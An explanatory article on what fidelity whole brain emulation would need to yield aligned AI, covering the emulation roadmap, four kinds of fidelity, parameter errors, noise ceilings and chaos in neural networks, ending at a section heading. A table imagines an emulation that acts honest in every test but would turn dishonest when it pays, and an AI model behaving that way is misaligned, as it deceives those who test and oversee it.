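# What simulation fidelity whole brain emulation would need as a route to aligned AI

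## What a brain emulation is and why it is proposed as a route to safe AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into software. Engineers would scan the brain's structure in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. The model should then act much as the original brain would have. Science fiction writers call the idea "uploading". The standard technical account is Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. As of 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, or even faithfully emulated the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm.

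Some people who worry about advanced AI are interested in brain emulation because an emulated human might be a powerful software mind that already has human values. Whether it would have them depends on how exactly the emulation copies the person's brain.

### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

A neuron is a cell that processes and passes on electrical signals. Its branching dendrites collect signals from other cells, and a long fibre, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

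Every neuron has a small voltage across its outer membrane. Ion channels, which are protein pores in that membrane, open and close to let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through, and this changes the voltage. If the voltage climbs past a threshold, sodium channels open in a cascade, and the voltage shoots up and falls back within a few milliseconds. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon toward other cells. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for it in 1952, when computing a single spike on a hand-cranked calculator took eight hours.

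Neurons signal to one another at synapses. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases chemicals called neurotransmitters, which bind to receptors on the receiving cell and raise or lower its voltage. The size of this voltage change is the strength of the synapse. A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, puts the number of synapses in a human brain at 170 trillion. Their strengths change with use, some for less than a second and some for years, and over weeks synapses also form and disappear. The brain learns through these changes, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Other chemicals, called neuromodulators, spread more widely and alter how groups of neurons respond, which affects mood, attention and learning.

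A connectome is a map of neurons and the synapses that connect them. Researchers published the first in 1986, for the roundworm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons, and have since mapped the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000. A connectome leaves out much about how the mapped parts behave. Electron microscopes, which produced nearly all the existing maps, show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. For instance, some synapses are "silent" because they lack a certain receptor, and Sandberg and Bostrom noted that they look the same as working synapses in electron microscope images.

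### Recording, mapping and running a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps. The first is to record what neurons do in a living animal. Electrodes pick up individual spikes with millisecond precision, but only from hundreds or a few thousand cells. Microscopes can watch up to about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex using fluorescent proteins that glow when a cell is active, but in many kinds of neuron the glow is too slow to reveal every spike. Because passive recording shows only correlations, experimenters can also test cause and effect by switching chosen neurons on or off with light and seeing how the rest respond.

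Mapping comes after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software then traces every neuron from section to section, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, which recovers some of the chemical information that the older method misses.

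In the third step, modellers build a computer model that gives each neuron a set of equations. These may describe a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or model the ion channels in each stretch of dendrite. The modellers adjust the equations' parameters, such as how strong a synapse is or how fast a cell recovers after firing, until the model matches the recordings. They test the result against recordings they held back, and they can connect the model to a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

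The 2008 roadmap divided the work differently, into scanning the brain, interpreting the scan and running the simulation. Recording from the living brain was not one of its main stages, and Sandberg and Bostrom treated how much of a neuron's function one could deduce from its image as an open research question. Inferring function from structure is still an unsolved challenge, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who expect single-neuron recordings of whole mammalian brains to stay out of reach for the foreseeable future. A human emulation would therefore have to get most of its parameters from dead tissue, using rules learned from smaller animals. The short summary of the project, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier to better models. Gaps in the data lead to wrong parameters, which make an emulation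 harder to trust.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though the words are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description. They borrowed the term "emulation" from computing, where an emulator of an old computer copies what the processor and memory do with stored information but ignores the electronics underneath.

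Their stricter version is mathematical. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O(t) its outputs. A rule f turns the present state into the next one, and a rule g reads off the output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it stays within a set tolerance of the brain and produces the same outputs. The simulation is also an emulation if F is the same as the brain's rule f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This condition excludes models that produce the right outputs through a clever choice of G while their internal processes are quite different from the brain's.

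Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. It is a simulation, and it is likely to fail in situations unlike those in the diary, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to reconstruct the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the writer never recorded, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

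The same gap would exist for values. A diary may record that its writer kept promises without showing what would have led the writer to break one. People with many different characters could have written the same pages, and they would behave differently only under pressures that the pages do not describe.

Zanichelli and colleagues propose a minimum standard for "emulation" so that the word isn't applied to every brain model. They grade models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, neuromodulation and time resolution, and they reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the original's neurons. A model that meets the standard is only a candidate, and its fidelity can be measured only by comparing its predictions with the biological original. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) lists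 fewer essentials: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like systems, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with that activity. No existing model has all of them.

### The hope for alignment

An AI system is aligned if it acts on aims that people would want it to have, including in situations its developers did not foresee. This is hard to achieve because nobody can write out human values in full, and a system that learns from a measurable stand-in for them, such as the approval of human raters, may pursue the stand-in instead.

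Emulation seems to offer a way to give software human values without anyone having to specify them. A person's affections, scruples and sense of fairness depend on the physical organisation of the brain, so an exact enough copy of the brain should preserve them. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the report of a meeting of about thirty researchers near Oxford, describes the product as software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". Emulations might replace AI built by other means, or copies of trusted people might do a great deal of careful work while others build that AI.

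The word "based" matters because a model can derive from a human brain and still differ from it in its judgement or its capacity for remorse. In the workshop report, the strategy also depends on other advanced AI not arriving too soon, on a concerted effort being able to speed up emulation, and on that effort not creating new dangers. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) repeated the hope a year later in much the same terms.

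People closer to the engineering are more guarded. Zanichelli and colleagues mention alignment in one sentence, after basic science and medicine, and say only that emulation might ease the problem. Schons, who led that project, came to the subject mainly out of concern about AI but is now less sure that emulation will help, given how fast AI is developing. The LessWrong memo concludes that emulations are unlikely to arrive in time. Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people, which would make them generic human brains without any particular person's memories. That would weaken the hope of safe AI even if everything else went well, because people trust someone whose character they know, and a composite would have no past conduct to judge.

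### Levels of detail and scale separation

Sandberg and Bostrom used a scale of eleven levels, adapted from a scheme by the neuroscientist John Fiala, to describe how much of the brain a model might have to include.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions and the links between them |
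| 3 | Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression |
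| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins assemble |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell these assemblies sit |
| 10 | Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Emulating the brain in finer detail takes more computing power, and at level 11 the amount needed may be prohibitive in principle. A more abstract emulation requires more understanding of the brain. Physicists know very well how molecules interact, but nobody could work out from theory what a given region of cortex computes. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two were more optimistic about more abstract models, and two thought that early emulations might have to go as deep as level 8 or 9. Fiala thought that capturing an individual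 brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing the full contribution of ion channels and of chance events at synapses would probably take level 6 or deeper. The roadmap presents these views only as expert guesses.

An emulation can work at a level above the lowest only if the brain has what the roadmap calls scale separation, meaning that one can compute the behaviour at some higher level without tracking the levels below it. Lasers have this property, and so do digital computers, since one can follow a program's logic without tracking the currents in the chips. Turbulent fluids do not, because small eddies keep altering the large ones, so a forecast of the large-scale flow has to include eddies of every size.

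Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain resembles the laser in this respect, and they listed scale separation among the assumptions of whole brain emulation. They wrote that emulation would be infeasible if someone showed that there is no level at which the details below can be left out. They also cited a finding that weighs against their assumption. Stimulating a single neuron can sway an animal's decision about what it senses, so very small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. They proposed emulating a small piece of nervous system at a given level and comparing it with the original. If the emulation reproduced the functions that matter, they would infer that the levels below can be left out for that piece.

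### Chaos and noise in the roadmap

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. No scan is perfect, so a model of a chaotic brain would start from a slightly wrong state and eventually behave differently from the original, which means it would not meet the strict definition of simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom point out in a footnote that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so the brain very plausibly contains chaotic dynamics and is not strictly simulable.

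They responded by relaxing the requirement. People think coherently even though their brains are noisy, so a weaker form of emulation might need only a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Nobody could then distinguish the emulation's course from one the original might have taken. The main text therefore allows an emulation to differ from its original, as long as it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise or chaos.

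Some events in a synapse involve so few molecules that their outcome is random. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a good pseudorandom number generator could reproduce this noise, and they rated it "very unlikely" that an emulation would need true randomness. They gave the same rating to the need to capture the brain's activity at the moment of scanning. Without it, the emulated person would probably lose the memory of the last stretch before the scan, but people whose brain activity temporarily stopped when they nearly drowned in icy water have recovered and were still themselves.

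Sandberg and Bostrom expected that an emulation whose synapses never changed would be severely confused and unable to form lasting memories. If its synapses changed by slightly wrong rules, the fault might be harder to detect. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the likely result to the effects of long-term drug use, where the person is still recognisable but their learning, emotions and personality have changed.

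The footnote's remedy fits some of these errors better than others. A misplaced spike or a voltage that is slightly off at one moment is an error in the simulated brain's state, and the brain's own noise causes similar changes all the time. A synapse that is always too strong, or a faulty learning rule, is an error in the model's parameters. Such an error can be smaller than the noise at every moment and still add up, because unlike noise it always pushes in the same direction. An emulation might therefore diverge from the original's exact spikes within a fraction of a second and remain the same person, or it might pass every short test and drift into someone else over months. Which errors would matter for safety, and can they be avoided?

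## Four meanings of a faithful emulation

Whether an error matters depends on what the emulation has to preserve. An emulation might fire the same spikes as the original brain, show the same overall patterns of activity, make the same choices or hold the same values. People use "fidelity" for all of these, and an emulation can have one kind without another.

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom ranked several degrees of success, none of them defined specifically by values. A "functional" emulation shows brain-like activity, such as deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation has the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do. An "individual" emulation has activity that resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. This criterion is only comparative, so an emulation could meet it and still differ from the person in some important way. An emulation ranks higher still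 if people who know the original cannot tell the two apart. Sandberg and Bostrom set that criterion aside because it was poorly understood and hard to measure.

### Spikes, statistics, behaviour and values

*Trajectory fidelity* means the model produces the same spikes at the same times as the original brain would have, given the same inputs. Anyone testing for it must decide how far a spike may shift before it counts as different (perhaps two milliseconds) and how long the match must last.

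*Statistical fidelity* means that the model's activity has the same probabilities and patterns as the brain's, though individual runs differ. If researchers could return a brain to exactly the same state a thousand times and let it run, chance events in its cells would lead to a thousand different recordings. A thousand runs of a statistically faithful model would produce a set of recordings indistinguishable from the brain's set. Researchers cannot measure all of these probabilities, so they compare summaries such as firing rates and how often pairs of neurons fire together. The roadmap's relaxed standard, which lets an emulation take any course that the original might have taken, requires statistical fidelity.

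*Behavioural fidelity* means that the model acts as the original would, as often as the original would, across situations. In symbols, for every situation s and action a,

P_model(a | s) = P_person(a | s).

The definition includes how often a behavior occurs. If someone loses their temper about once a year, a model that never does so, or does so every week, is a poor copy.

*Value fidelity* means that the model keeps the original person's aims, scruples and way of revising them, including under new conditions and over long periods. The way of revising matters because people change their minds, so a copy that kept every opinion from the day of the scan would, after decades, no longer resemble the person.

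Each pair of these can come apart:

| The model has | It lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory fidelity | Statistical fidelity | A model replays one recorded minute spike for spike, and does so identically on every run, although the brain would have varied. |
| Behavioural fidelity | Trajectory fidelity | A model makes the same choices as the person, equally often, with its spikes at different times. |
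| Trajectory fidelity | Value fidelity | A model matches every spike for the first second, but a faulty learning rule makes it callous within a year. |
| Statistical fidelity | Behavioural fidelity | A model has the right firing rates and correlations, but its wiring sends commands for the left arm to the right arm. |
| Statistical fidelity | Value fidelity | A model's activity looks normal, but it lacks a small circuit that becomes active only when the person is tempted to betray a friend. |
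| Behavioural fidelity | Value fidelity | A model acts like an honest person in every situation anyone has tried, and will stop when dishonesty pays well enough. |

Most of these examples depend on limited time or limited testing. A model that matched the original's spikes forever, on any input, would also move its muscles the same way and have the same values. But trajectory fidelity over one second guarantees very little about the following year.

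Value fidelity can also survive when the other kinds fail. Epilepsy medicine changes the statistics of a person's brain activity, and a stroke may take away their speech, yet in both cases the person may want the same things as before. A brain also doesn't repeat the same spikes when the same thing happens to it twice. Alignment therefore doesn't require trajectory fidelity, but it does require more than behavioural fidelity in a limited set of tests.

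### State errors and parameter errors

The rule f turns the brain's present state x(t) into the next one. It contains constants such as synapse strengths and the speed at which they change. A *state error* is a mistake in x(t) at one moment, and a *parameter error* is a lasting mistake in f or its constants.

A very small model shows how differently they behave. Suppose that the activity of a group of neurons keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next and receives an input of 1:

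x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 1.

The activity settles at 10, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. If a copy starts at 11, it has a state error of 1. That error shrinks by a tenth at every step, so it is about 0.12 after twenty steps and 0.005 after fifty. If another copy starts at exactly 10 but keeps 91% of its value at each step instead of 90%, it rises to about 11.1 and stays there. An error of about 1% in a constant has produced a permanent error of 11% in the activity, and comparing the two systems' states at the start, when both were at 10, would not have revealed it.

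State errors don't always fade in real neural circuits, and in a chaotic circuit they grow. Even then, a small state error mostly affects which of the brain's possible courses the model follows, whereas a parameter error changes which courses are possible and how likely each one is. State errors therefore threaten trajectory fidelity first, while parameter errors can reduce all four kinds of fidelity.

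The boundary between the two depends on the timescale. Synapse strengths hardly change during a conversation, so one can treat them as constants, but over a year of learning they are part of the brain's changing state. The importance of an error depends on whether it fades. Later learning may correct a synapse that starts out slightly too strong, but if the scan missed the synapses that stored a childhood memory, no learning rule can bring the memory back.

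*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* splits emulation into scanning a brain and finding a functional model of its parts. Either step can introduce parameter errors. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, give an example from scanning. When researchers mapped a fruit fly larva's brain, manual proofreading suggested that the reconstruction had left out some synaptic connections. Linssen and Koene think similar omissions in the reconstruction of a human brain could erase or distort memories.

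Running the model can add further errors. A computer advances a simulation in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons fire in sync when they should not. The false synchrony disappears as the steps get shorter, but halving their length typically doubles the computation. Some models also save memory by storing numbers in eight bits or fewer. Eight bits allow only 256 values for a synapse's strength, so nearly every synapse has a small, permanent error.

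### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect emulation would sometimes disagree with its original, because people do not always make the same choice in the same situation. Suppose a person picks option A on 90% of identical occasions and option B on the rest. A perfect emulation does the same, and the two choose independently. They both pick A on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of paired trials and both pick B on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. The person's own choices on two occasions would also match 82% of the time. This is the noise ceiling, because an emulation cannot match the original better than the original matches itself. An emulation that picks A only 80% of the time agrees with the person on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of trials.

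Agreement can be a misleading score. If the person picks A on 90% of trials, a model that always picks A would agree with them 90% of the time and beat the perfect emulation, even though it misses every trial on which the person picks B. If B means refusing an order, those refusals may be the most important thing about the person. And if the person picks A and B equally often, every model agrees with them half the time. A better measure compares how often the person and the emulation pick each option.

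Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they score models against recordings. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, treat a recording as a repeatable response plus noise. The noise may come from chance events in neurons, from activity unrelated to the stimulus or from the recording device. If the repeatable part has variance σ_s² and the noise has variance σ_η², then the highest correlation that a model can reach with the average of n recordings is

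√(σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_η²/n)).

When the noise is as large as the repeatable part, the ceiling is 0.71 for one recording and 0.89 for the average of four. A model with no variability of its own can reach this ceiling by predicting the average response perfectly. It would lack statistical fidelity, like the model that always picks A.

*TRIBE* (2025) applies the idea to a model that predicts people's brain responses to films, measured by fMRI, a scan that tracks blood oxygen. Each participant watched two of the films twice, and the similarity between the scans from the two viewings set the ceiling, the highest correlation the model could reach. If the scans correlated at 0.25, for instance, the ceiling would be 0.63. The model's correlation averaged 54% of the ceiling. *TRIBE* equates this with 54% of the explainable variance, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation,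 so the true share is nearer 30%.

The noise ceiling is also hard to measure in a person. Suppose a person picks A 90% of the time and an emulation picks it 80% of the time. Experimenters would need about 200 independent trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. An operator can keep the emulation's trials independent by resetting it to a saved state after each one, but a person remembers the last trial, gets tired and may reconsider.

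In experiments on moral choices, people fall well short of that number. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, who decided which of two fictional patients should get a kidney. Some cases were repeated in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. At one answer per session, that gives at most ten answers per case, too few to reliably tell a person who picks A 90% of the time from one who picks it 80% of the time, since either could easily pick it eight or nine times out of ten. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a similar study with 1,410 participants, in which six cases came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. People answered two of the cases more consistently than the others, so a single ceiling would not work for all moral questions.

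Someone who answers a question differently a week later may have wavered or changed their mind. Maier and colleagues point out that a subject's internal state can alter their response from one trial to the next, so truly identical trials are an idealisation. One common way of estimating the noise ceiling counts these real changes as noise and sets the ceiling too low, which makes a mediocre model look nearly perfect. This mistake would be serious for value fidelity, because how a person revises their opinions is one of the things the emulation is supposed to keep, and a test that treats every revision as noise would not penalise a model for missing all of them.

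### The minimal brain emulation

A standard can also specify what the model must contain. Zanichelli and colleagues do this with scales that run from "pure simulation" to "minimal brain emulation", the strictest row of their table. Their short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, has a looser minimum.

| Feature | Pure simulation | Strictest row, "minimal brain emulation" | Minimum in the short summary |
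|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly with non-neuronal cells | Diverse |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and pruning of connections | Not mentioned |
| Neuron model | Not specified | Neurons divided into compartments | At least point neurons |
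| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not mentioned |
| Time resolution | None, or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | The timescale of spikes |

A point neuron is a single unit with no branches, while a compartment model divides the cell into segments and calculates a voltage for each. The two versions of the minimum differ greatly. A frozen emulation, which simulates neural activity without plasticity and so cannot learn, could meet the looser version. The short summary is stricter about "whole brain", though, requiring 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons asks for millisecond time steps, adds a virtual body to the list and notes that no official definition exists.

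Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a model that meets the minimum is still only a candidate for faithfulness. The table covers the kinds of parts a model has and how finely it represents them, but not whether their parameter values are right. A model with every synapse in the correct place but 10% too strong would qualify as a minimal brain emulation, even though those errors might give it seizures.

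Zanichelli and colleagues have separate scales for what a model does, covering how complex its behaviour is, how much of the original's personality it shows, whether it copes with situations unlike those used to build it, and whether it can learn over seconds, days or years. The upper ends of these scales come close to value fidelity, but existing models are far below them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares twelve landmark simulations and describes their connectivity as strong but their behavioural validation as limited.

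### Tests and mechanisms

Linssen and Koene, who work at the Carboncopies Foundation, an organisation devoted to mind uploading, would define fidelity as how closely the emulation's results match the person's on a large battery of tests. Some tests measure properties of the network, such as its firing rates, the intervals between spikes and its response to stimuli. Others come from psychology and include finding a way through a maze, recalling a figure after a delay, planning a series of moves, understanding other people and retrieving private memories. The emulation should match the person's scores rather than improve on them, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

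The proposal would help engineers choose between uses of computing power, such as shorter time steps and more compartments per neuron. Nobody can work out from theory which of these would help more, but engineers could run both versions through a battery of tests and see which came closer to the person.

No standard battery of tests exists, and Linssen and Koene do not know which tests are essential or what score would be good enough. They regard even a comprehensive battery as a "necessary, but not sufficient" criterion. Many of the tests they describe measure skill, and a kind person and a ruthless copy of them might do equally well at mazes.

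Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), a grant-maker's notes from an interview with a computational neuroscientist, describes a related weakness in research on single neurons. Researchers pick a measure of accuracy, adjust their model until it does well on that measure, and then use the same measure to judge it. They don't learn how much the things it leaves out matter. A set of tests for a whole person would have the same flaw if engineers used it both to tune the emulation and to approve it.

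A system with nothing like a brain inside it can also produce good results. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduces a dataset for building language-model imitations of particular people, cites a 2024 project that built such imitations of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the imitations reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. This high score shows that a person's survey answers are fairly easy to predict from an interview. But like the model trained on a diary, the imitation may fail on a decision unlike anything in the interview or the survey.

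This is the main argument for requiring the internal mechanism to match as well, and Linssen and Koene accept it. They compare two ways of forecasting the weather: extrapolating from the temperature and rain of previous days, and simulating atmospheric currents. Both may forecast equally well on ordinary days, but the simulation should do better in conditions that its makers never used to adjust it, because it represents what causes the weather.

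*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* sets a more demanding standard. It defines a simulation as sharing only a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate also has the same relevant physical properties and works by the same causal processes. A computer model of a forest fire, for example, reproduces how the fire spreads but produces no heat, and the same grid of numbers could equally represent an epidemic. By this definition, a brain emulation on an ordinary computer would still be a simulation, since its chips contain no ions flowing through membranes. The distinction may matter for consciousness, but it matters less for predicting an emulation's behavior, because that depends on how each state leads to the next, and software can reproduce those steps in a different material.

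A model with the right kinds of parts but the wrong constants will carry its mistakes into every new situation, so matching the mechanism is not enough either. The available data also limit how closely anyone can match it. University of Warwick's *how close are we to a digital twin human brain* presents a scale on which achievable fidelity depends on how detailed, complete and easy to update the measurements are. Tests are needed to find out whether the constants are close enough, but passing them can count as evidence about untested situations only if the mechanism matches. An emulation trusted with real power would meet many such situations, and rare dangerous behaviour needs its own tests.

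Slow changes are harder still to test. Linssen and Koene expect that moving from a body to a computer would itself change a person's needs, desires and goals. They suggest running the first set of tests immediately after the upload, before experience has had time to change the person. Those tests would help reveal missing memories and damaged skills, but a faulty learning rule would have done almost no harm by then. By the time its effects showed, the emulation would have had months of experience that the original never had, and its operators would have no original to compare it with.

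## How fast small differences grow in neural circuits

In the model x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 1, a copy that starts with the wrong activity gradually approaches the correct activity. An equally simple rule makes small differences grow. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6 and 0.6 becomes 0.2. Sequences that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 are 0.0002 apart after one step and about 0.1 apart after ten. A few steps later they bear no relation to each other, although the rule involves no chance and both numbers stay between 0 and 1.

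In a chaotic neural circuit, a small error in the model's state, such as a slightly wrong voltage in one neuron, would grow until the model and the brain were firing entirely different spikes. How long that takes depends mostly on how fast errors grow, and only a little on how small they are at the start.

### Lyapunov exponents and the prediction horizon

Suppose that two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ apart. After a time t, the distance between them is roughly

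δ(t) ≈ δ e^(λt).

λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a very small difference grows or shrinks. Strictly, it is the value that (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ) approaches as the starting difference δ shrinks to zero and the time t grows without limit. Per step, λ is ln 2 (about 0.69) for the doubling rule and ln 0.9 (about −0.11) for the model whose errors fade. A system is chaotic if λ is positive and its activity stays within bounds.

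Let Δ be the largest error that a modeller will tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon, the time for which the model remains accurate enough:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the starting error, better measurements extend it very slowly. Suppose that errors grow e-fold (by a factor of about 2.7) every 20 milliseconds, that a model's voltages start out wrong by 0.01 millivolts, and that the modeller tolerates errors of up to 10 millivolts. The horizon is then 20 ms × ln(1,000), or about 0.14 seconds. Measuring the starting voltages a million times more accurately adds 20 ms × ln(1,000,000), or only about 0.28 seconds. To follow the original for a full minute, the starting error would have to be e^3,000 times smaller than the tolerated one, a factor with more than 1,300 digits. Halving the error growth rate λ,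 by contrast, would double the horizon.

A network whose state consists of N variables has N Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction in which a small push can move the state. These exponents make up its Lyapunov spectrum, and the sum of the positive ones is an upper bound on the entropy rate, which measures how quickly knowledge of the starting state becomes less useful for predicting later states. If the entropy rate grows in proportion to the number of neurons, physicists call the chaos extensive.

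*Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) derives the whole spectrum for a model that Sompolinsky and colleagues introduced in 1988, in which many randomly connected units exchange smoothly varying firing rates instead of spikes. The model becomes chaotic once the connections are strong enough. This chaos is extensive, meaning that small errors can grow in more independent directions in a larger network, though they need not grow any faster. The brain's neurons communicate by spikes, however, and researchers have found it harder to agree on spiking models.

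### The balanced state

Cortical neurons fire so irregularly that their spikes look random. Each neuron typically has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, so if its inputs varied independently, their fluctuations should nearly average out and the neuron should fire at regular intervals. The cell's spike mechanism does not seem to cause the irregularity, because an isolated neuron gives much the same response each time it receives the same fluctuating current.

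Carl van Vreeswijk and Haim Sompolinsky proposed an explanation in 1996. In their model, each neuron receives strong excitation, which pushes its voltage towards the threshold for a spike, and almost equally strong inhibition, which pushes it away. The two nearly cancel, and the neuron fires when a chance fluctuation carries its voltage over the threshold.

The arithmetic depends on how strong the synapses are. Suppose a neuron has K excitatory inputs, each of strength J/√K, and each input fires m times on average in a short window. The total excitation then has a mean of mJ√K and a standard deviation of about J√m. With K = 10,000 and m = 0.1, the mean is 10J and the standard deviation is about 0.3J. If inhibition has the same mean, the two means cancel, but the fluctuations remain because they are independent, and their size doesn't depend on K. The balance needs no fine-tuning, because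 when excitation gets ahead, the inhibitory neurons also fire more and bring it back.

The neurons in this model were binary, each either on or off. In *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?*, Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme (2009) recount that flipping a single neuron made the network diverge from its original course faster than exponentially. A rough count suggests why. The flip changes the input to about K other neurons by an amount proportional to 1/√K. The share of those neurons close enough to their threshold to flip as a result is also proportional to 1/√K, so about √K of them flip. With 1,000 connections per neuron, one changed neuron becomes about thirty in a single step. This multiplication has no upper limit as K grows, so the Lyapunov exponent of the idealised large network is infinite.

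A binary neuron is either active or inactive, so the smallest possible error in this model is one neuron in the wrong state. Models with continuous voltages allow much smaller errors, and some of these models behave very differently.

### Stable networks that one spike can derail

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest neuron models that includes a voltage. The voltage leaks towards a resting level and jumps when a spike arrives from another cell. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. If two copies of such a neuron have slightly different voltages, the leak shrinks the difference, and an incoming spike moves both voltages by the same amount.

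Jahnke and colleagues proved that this stability can extend to a whole network of inhibitory neurons. They compared two runs in which the same spikes occur in the same order but at slightly different times. When a spike arrives, the timing error of the receiving neuron becomes

new error = c × (old error) + (1 − c) × (error in the spike's arrival),

where c is between 0 and 1. This is a weighted average, so it can't be larger than the larger of the two errors that went into it. The biggest error in the network therefore never grows. The network still fires irregularly, usually for a long time, before it settles into a repeating pattern.

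The same networks became chaotic when Jahnke and colleagues replaced enough of the inhibitory connections with excitatory ones, or made the synapses respond slowly enough. The Lyapunov exponent rose smoothly through zero. Firing was highly irregular on both sides of the transition, so irregular firing in a recording is not evidence of chaos.

Negative exponents don't guarantee predictability either. Monteforte and Wolf (2011), in *Reservoirs of Stability*, simulated balanced networks of up to 100,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, all inhibitory. They found no positive exponents, and in densely connected networks small errors shrank by a factor of e about every 10 milliseconds. When they suppressed a single spike, the neurons that would have received it got slightly less inhibition, so they fired a few extra spikes, which inhibited other neurons. Overall, about one extra spike offset the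 missing one, and the network's average firing rate hardly changed.

The pattern of spikes, however, diverged exponentially from the pattern in the undisturbed run. The rate of divergence was about 0.9 times the number of connections per neuron times the average firing rate. With 1,000 connections and 10 spikes per second, that is 9,000 per second, so the difference grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 0.1 milliseconds. The divergence was this fast partly because the model's synapses act instantly, while a real synapse takes up to a millisecond or so to pass on a signal.

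Monteforte and Wolf explain the combination of stability and sensitivity with *flux tubes*. They picture each course that the network can follow as running down the middle of a narrow tube in the space of all possible states. An error that leaves the network inside its tube dies out. A larger error carries it into a neighbouring tube, and neighbouring tubes separate exponentially. They pushed the simulated networks in random directions and found that the probability that an error of size ε causes divergence is

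P(ε) = 1 − exp(−ε/ε_ft),

where ε_ft is the typical radius of a tube. An error as large as the radius has a 63% chance of derailing the network, and an error a tenth as large has a chance of about 10%. The tubes also get thinner as the network grows. With a hundred times as many neurons, and the same number of connections each, they are only a tenth as wide.

A Lyapunov exponent doesn't capture this sensitivity at all, because it describes infinitely small errors, which always stay inside the tube. The horizon formula also fails, because in a network with flux tubes, measuring the starting state more precisely could turn a model that diverges from the original within milliseconds into one that follows it indefinitely, provided that nothing disturbs the model or the original afterwards. But a single synapse failing to pass on a spike is sometimes enough to push the network out of its tube.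 The chance that one such failure will do this is the same in large and small networks, and real synapses fail often.

### Ordinary chaos and sparse chaos

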